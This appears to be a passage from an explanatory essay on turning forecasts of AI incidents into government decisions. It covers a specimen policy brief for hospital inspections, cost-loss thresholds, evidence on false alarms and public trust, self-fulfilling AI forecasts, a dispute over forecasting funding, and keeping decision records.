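Suppose forecaster A gives hospitals a 30% chance of a serious AI incident next March. The reader is the inspections official from the cost-loss example, who can spend $1 million to prevent a $10 million loss. A weak brief might read:

> AI-related risks to hospitals are growing rapidly and could have catastrophic consequences. Experts assess that a serious incident in the near future is unlikely but remains a realistic possibility. The forecast comes from a proven source with a Brier skill score of 0.11. Officials should consider proportionate measures and keep the situation under review.

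A better one takes half a page:

> **For decision by 22 February 2027: extra inspections of hospital AI systems in March**
>
> We recommend inspecting all hospitals. The chance of an incident is about three times the level at which inspections pay for themselves.
>
> *Forecast.* There is a 30% chance that, between 1 and 31 March 2027, an AI fault or an AI-run attack will close at least one hospital emergency department for 24 hours or more. The plausible range is 15% to 50%. These figures assume no extra inspections.
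>
> *Track record.* The forecaster has made 100 monthly forecasts across ten sectors. Incidents followed 6 of the 20 forecasts of 30% and 4 of the 80 forecasts of 5%. Inspecting only after the 30% forecasts would have cost $60 million in inspections and incidents, compared with $100 million for inspecting every month or never. The record is short, so our confidence is moderate.
>
> *Threshold.* Inspections cost $1 million and would prevent a loss of about $10 million if an incident were otherwise going to happen, so they are worthwhile if the chance of an incident is above 10%.
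>
> *Options.* The expected cost, including any incident, is $3 million with no inspections, $2 million if we inspect half the hospitals and $1 million if we inspect them all.
>
> *What would change the forecast.* If the supplier's repair for the fault reported this month is running in every hospital by 1 March, the chance falls to about 5% and we would advise against inspections. If a second hospital reports the same fault, the chance rises to about 40%.

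The weak version defines neither the event nor the period, so nobody could show that it was wrong. "Unlikely" and "realistic possibility" are different bands on the British scale, so a reader can't tell which applies. "Could have catastrophic consequences" gives the severity without a probability, which may lead the reader to overestimate the chance. Most officials won't understand the skill score, and a betting return would be no better. The brief also omits the threshold and the cost of every option. Its advice to keep the situation under review amounts to choosing no inspections, which costs $2 million more on average than inspecting every hospital.

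The range in the better version comes from the record. Six incidents in 20 months would be surprising if the true rate were much below 15% or much above 50%. The official should still base the decision on the 30% estimate, because the expected loss depends on the best single estimate. The range shows whether more research could reverse the decision. Here both ends are above the 10% threshold, so waiting for a better forecast would waste time. After a forecast of 5%, the same calculation gives a range of about 2% to 12%. The official should not inspect, but refining the estimate might be worthwhile if it costs little, because the range extends above 10%.

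The recommendation comes first and contains no percentage. If the private office cuts everything technical, the phrase "three times as likely as it would need to be" may remain, and it gives the minister most of the information needed for the decision.

Before sending the brief, the writer can ask a few people outside the field to read it and explain it in their own words, a test that Issues in Science and Technology recommends. If one of them takes a 30% chance of an incident to mean that 30% of hospitals will have one, the writer should rewrite the forecast.

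## False alarms, prevented harms and whether forecasts change decisions

An official who follows good forecasts will often act and then see nothing happen. Forecaster A gave a 30% chance of a serious AI incident to 20 sector-months, and 14 of them passed without one. The inspections official was right to act on all 20 warnings, although a newspaper could accurately report that 70% of them were false alarms. The inspections cost $20 million, including $14 million in the months without an incident, and prevented $60 million of losses in the other six.

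### Why a sound threshold produces mostly false alarms

An official whose protection is cheap compared with the loss it prevents should act on warnings with probabilities far below 30%, even though most of them will be false alarms. Roulston and Smith apply the cost-loss model to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Six villagers who each leave work for an hour at $10 lose $60, while a wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs $600. The ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though as many as 90% of his cries could be false.

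The actual share of false warnings depends on how far the forecasts exceed the threshold. With a 10% threshold and forecasts spread evenly from 0% to 100%, those above the threshold would average 55%, and 45% of warnings would be false. When the event is rare, most forecasts are low. Those above the threshold might average only 20%, which would make 80% of warnings false.

Officials who try to reduce false alarms can easily make matters worse. If the inspectorate acted only on forecasts above 50%, it would have no false alarms because it would never inspect, and it would lose the $40 million that A's forecasts save it.

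An official who fears one ruinous month more than a high average loss should accept even more false alarms. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) considers a month of daily warnings about a hazard that strikes on one day in 30, with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. To minimise the average loss, the forecaster should warn on 8% of the days when nothing happens, but to minimise the loss in an unusually bad month, the forecaster should warn on 23% of them.

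For the gravest AI risks, there may never be a true alarm. If safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics are worth buying at an annual risk of 0.02%, a government facing exactly that risk would buy them every year but need them, on average, in one year out of 5,000.

### Whether false alarms erode trust

False alarms do more harm if they teach people to ignore warnings. Researchers have looked for this effect in American tornado warnings because about three-quarters of them are false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) compared survey answers from about 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States with county records. The share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action. Residents' impressions of that share didn't match the records either, and they overestimated the warnings' accuracy.

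Casualty figures suggest the opposite. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by Simmons and Sutter, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, after controlling for tornado strength and warning length. Deaths are better evidence than survey answers, but areas differ in ways that are hard to control for. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022) interviewed 23 survivors of two deadly tornadoes in Georgia. The survivors had followed the threat closely, but many had nowhere safe to go. If researchers had only counted who took shelter, they could have mistaken these survivors for people who had stopped listening to warnings.

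*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports an experiment that randomly assigned members of the British public to accurate or error-prone forecasts of extreme seasons. In one group, nearly half of all seasons brought a false alarm, compared with 13% with accurate forecasts. People who saw more false alarms offered less money for protection after a warning. Missed alarms made people offer more, whether or not they had just received a warning. Both effects were small compared with the effect of the stated probability, which is a good reason to include the probability in warnings.

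Studies of wartime alerts have found similar results. In October 2024, Israel's earthquake system mistook a planned military explosion for an earthquake and alerted more than a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards and found them still willing to follow alerts, though less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts. One false alarm is a mild test of that willingness. *Civil response to government alerts declines during Russian invasion of Ukraine* used location data from 17 million mobile devices to study more than 3,000 alerts. People sought shelter quickly, but their response weakened over time. False alarms could explain the decline, but so could fatigue or growing familiarity with the war.

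Overall, the evidence suggests that false alarms modestly reduce trust. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC, 2025) lists three ways to limit this loss: state the uncertainty, explain why a false alarm occurred, and raise the trigger level. The first two have almost no downside. Raising the trigger level means missing more events, so an agency should do it only if it has evidence that people are ignoring its warnings.

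Roulston and Smith calculate how far to raise the warning threshold. In their simplest model, compliance equals the threshold, so 60% of people obey a service that warns only when the forecast probability is above 60%. If protection costs very little compared with the loss it prevents, and forecast probabilities are spread evenly, the best threshold is about 58%. With users who are slightly intolerant of false alarms and a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, the best threshold is about 30%, and raising the threshold from 1% to 30% cuts the expected cost by more than half. But when events are rare and users are very intolerant, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because forecasts are almost never high enough to persuade those users. AI incidents probably resemble that case. Roulston and Smith also say that little is known about how compliance actually varies with the threshold.

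An inspectorate can avoid part of the problem by committing in advance to act at 10%. If inspectors ignored half of A's warnings at random, A's value to the inspections official would fall from 0.44 to 0.22.

### A cost-loss model with memory

The ordinary cost-loss model treats each warning separately. *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for several misses in a row, since a second disaster does more damage to a city that hasn't recovered from the first. It adds another penalty for several false alarms in a row, to represent lost trust.

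One study compared two models from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, one based on physics and one on AI. According to the World Bank's *README* (2026) for the study's code, it tested five-day forecasts of temperature and wind in South Asian and southern European cities over about a year. In some southern European cities, the physics model predicted more of the extremes and was better for users with cheap protection, while the AI model raised fewer false alarms and was better for users with expensive protection.

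That reversal depends on the cost of protection, so the ordinary model could have shown it too. But the estimated value was also highly sensitive to the new penalties, which often overturned conclusions based on skill alone. The penalties were assumed to grow either geometrically, at one of two rates, or linearly, and an agency would need its own evidence to choose among these assumptions.

Forecaster A shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose A's four missed incidents hit the same sector in consecutive months, and each does twice the damage of the one before. They would cost $10 million, $20 million, $40 million and $80 million, a total of $150 million instead of $40 million. Following A's forecasts would then cost $170 million, compared with $100 million for inspecting every month, and A's value would fall from 0.44 to −0.78.

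### When the warning works

Suppose A gives 20 more warnings of 30%, the inspectorate acts on all of them, and the inspections prevent every incident. A's Brier score for those months is 0.09. Someone who said 10% every time would score 0.01, so A's skill score relative to that forecast is −8. Someone who said 0% every time would get a perfect score. A ministry that paid forecasters by their scores would fire A, even though, if the 30% was right, A's warnings prevented about six incidents and saved about $40 million.

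A forecast that doesn't specify the policy response may have no correct value. Suppose the risk is 30% without extra inspections and zero with them, and the inspectorate acts on any forecast above 10%. If A publishes a number above 10%, the inspectors come and the risk falls to zero. If A publishes 10% or less, they don't come and the risk stays at 30%. A can avoid this problem by forecasting the risk without extra inspections, as the specimen brief does, but a 30% forecast would trigger inspections, so nobody would observe what would have happened without them.

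One remedy is to score only the cases in which nobody acted, as conditional prediction markets do when they refund bets because the condition isn't met. But this removes the forecasts that mattered most. If the inspectorate acted on all of A's 30% warnings, only the 80 forecasts of 5% would remain. They could show whether A's 5% is calibrated, but not whether A can tell a dangerous month from a safe one. The remaining cases may also be unrepresentative. If officials ignore a warning only when they privately know that the sector is safe, few incidents will follow the ignored warnings, and A will look like an alarmist.

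The inspectorate could get stronger evidence by choosing 10 of the 20 warnings at random, inspecting only after those, and comparing the two groups. If A is right and inspections work, it should expect about three incidents in the uninspected months and none in the others. But even if inspections did nothing, three incidents would all fall in the uninspected months about one time in ten, so a trial this small would be weak evidence. Leaving ten months uninspected also costs an expected $20 million, and the harm falls on people who never agreed to it. Random selection is much easier to defend when the agency can afford only ten inspections anyway.

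Sometimes there is a natural comparison group. Yagoda-Biran and colleagues were able to compare people who received the Israeli alert with people outside the alert area. An AI agency could compare sectors whose forecasts are just above its 10% threshold with sectors whose forecasts are just below it, but it would need many forecasts near 10%, and A gives none.

The third remedy is to count near misses, such as faults that inspectors repaired before they caused harm. The resulting risk estimate depends on what fraction of those faults would have caused incidents. If inspectors find serious faults in 12 of the 20 months and half would have caused an incident, the true risk was 30%. If a quarter would have, it was 15%. An inspectorate that wants to justify its budget has a reason to choose the higher fraction. It also finds faults only where it looks, so it should inspect in a few randomly chosen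 months without a warning to learn how common faults are then.

People can disagree about what counts as a hit. In *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 residents of Japan's Kyushu region, most respondents counted a flood warning as correct if the river reached a hazardous level or overflowed. An AI agency could likewise define in advance which faults count as near misses and have someone outside the inspectorate classify them.

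None of these remedies is enough alone. An agency can combine them by publishing forecasts that assume no action, recording near misses, and choosing which warnings to inspect by lottery when it has more warnings than inspectors.

### Forecasts that speed up what they predict

A forecast can also cause the event it predicts. Sarma and colleagues explain that optimistic AI forecasts attract funding and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it by reducing investment. Their main example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular rate. The semiconductor industry planned around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies kept pace with the predicted rate because they expected their competitors to do so.

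Suppose a laboratory would develop a dangerous capability in 2030 if nobody published a forecast, but a respected panel publishes one predicting 2028. Investors respond by putting in more money, a rival speeds up, and the capability arrives in 2028. The panel gets an excellent accuracy score, even though its forecast brought the date forward and left the public two fewer years to prepare. Accuracy scores are therefore misleading when a forecast changes the outcome. For the same reason, they count a warning as wrong when it prevents the harm it predicted.

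Publishing AI timelines need not be harmful. Sarma and colleagues note that shared timelines can help people coordinate safety research and regulation. A forecast's benefit depends on whether regulators or developers respond faster, and nobody appears to have measured this for AI. A forecaster could give dates privately to regulators and publish only the estimated effects of safeguards, but outsiders could not then check the dates, and a leak would have the same effect as publication. Once a forecast is widely known, keeping it secret no longer helps, and the regulator can only try to use the time better than developers do.

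### The dispute over funding

Funders have put a lot of money into forecasting because they expect it to improve decisions. In 2026, Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction platform Manifold, argued that effective altruist funders should stop paying for it. He estimates that they have spent nearly $100 million and says this has produced no demonstrable gains. Malaria net charities can point to lives saved and animal welfare groups can count hens out of cages, but he knows of no case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision.

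Abramovitch thinks the forecasting field started with a tool and then looked for problems to solve with it. He argues that funders would pay for teams to answer important questions if forecasts were useful, but that most of the money has gone to platforms and tools. He also thinks forecasting is an enjoyable game that makes its players feel they are doing good. He is arguing against his own interest, since he has made money on prediction markets and would gain status if people thought forecasting useful.

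Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that much of the benefit is confidential. He says the institute has informed AI companies' policies for managing the risks of more capable models, advised senior American national security officials, and informed research at British and American agencies. He also points to citations in the *International AI Safety Report* and RAND's reports.

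Rosenberg's most specific public example is a grant programme. Forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament expected most existing AI benchmarks to become too easy within a few years. He says this partly inspired the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to launch a programme for better benchmarks, and the programme's public description cites the tournament.

Rosenberg acknowledges that his job and his institute's grants depend on the answer. He also concedes that forecasting has had far less impact than he hoped, and that fitting forecasts to what decision-makers need is still hard. He thinks the fair comparison is with think tanks, whose influence is also hard to trace.

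Abramovitch is right about the public evidence. Citations show that people read forecasts, but an author can cite a forecast that changed no decision. Confidential advice may have mattered a great deal, but outsiders can't judge it, and Rosenberg says the institute has mainly asked its own funders to assess it. The grant programme was a real decision, but a philanthropic one, and Rosenberg claims only partial credit for it. A forecast can also change a decision for the worse. One critic suggested that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have weakened companies' safety policies.

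That doesn't show the money was wasted. If AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the safeguards discussed earlier would be worth up to $12 billion a year. Forecasts that made a year of those safeguards one percentage point more likely would be worth up to $120 million, more than the whole sum in dispute. Abramovitch distrusts arguments that multiply a small percentage by a large number, because people are bad at estimating small percentages. Nobody knows whether the forecasts raised the chance of adoption by one percentage point or a hundredth of a point, or lowered it.

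Evidence of influence on governments is just as thin. The Swift Centre's director warned that ministers may never see the numbers. Anthropic acted on a forecast when it said it had met its safety threshold, but the forecast was the company's own. The US government closed the Policy Analysis Market because senators objected to betting on deaths, so the closure doesn't show whether the market's forecasts would have helped. Platforms can also close because they lose a sponsor, or survive without influencing anyone.

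Estimates of the value of weather forecasts also come mainly from calculation, although that field has had much longer to collect evidence. A systematic review of 175 journal articles and 15 policy reports on the forecasts' economic value found that most studies used theoretical models, fewer used observations, and fewer still used experiments. Estimates of the benefit varied by several orders of magnitude, even within narrow parts of the economy.

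### A decision record

An agency could settle the matter for itself by keeping a record. Before opening a forecast, the official writes down what they would do without it. Afterwards they write down what they decided, what each choice costs and what happened. The example below uses the inspections official's figures ($1 million for an inspection that prevents a $10 million loss) and four invented cases:

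| Sector | Plan before the forecast | Forecast | Decision after it | Expected gain from the change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | No inspection | 30% | Inspect | $3m − $1m = $2m | No incident; inspectors repaired one fault |
| Ports | Inspect | 5% | No inspection | $1m − $0.5m = $0.5m | No incident |
| Banks | No inspection | 5% | No inspection | $0 | No incident |
| Power | Inspect | 30% | Inspect | $0 | No incident |

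The agency's accounts would show no benefit from these forecasts, because it would have spent $2 million on inspections either way and no incident occurred. But according to the record, the agency moved one inspection from ports to hospitals because of the forecasts, which cut the expected number of incidents from 0.35 to 0.10. That reduction is worth $2.5 million, so the agency should pay up to that much for the four forecasts.

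The $2.5 million estimate is only as reliable as the forecasts. If A's 30% should have been 10%, the hospital inspection gained nothing. The agency should therefore check the expected gains against the untreated cases, the near misses and any lotteries. It can also compare its expected costs with the costs it paid. *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (2025) compares weather models on a related property, decision calibration, which the usual cost-loss analyses leave out.

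Officials who know a forecast is coming could write a careless first plan, which would exaggerate the forecast's influence. They could also write the plan after seeing the forecast and claim they had intended it all along. A time stamp prevents the second problem, and a standard default, such as acting on the base rate, reduces the first. The record must include forecasts that officials ignored, or it will contain only success stories. Where the details are secret, a national audit office could read the full record and publish the totals.

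A randomised trial would be better still. The agency could prepare forecasts for 40 decisions, give officials a random 20 of them, and compare the decisions made with and without forecasts. A researcher with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, said during the funding dispute that she knew of no such trial but was working on one. The difference between the groups could shrink if officials talk to one another. But because every decision in the trial provides evidence and incidents are rare, the agency could learn whether forecasts change decisions long before it could learn whether those changes prevented any harm.
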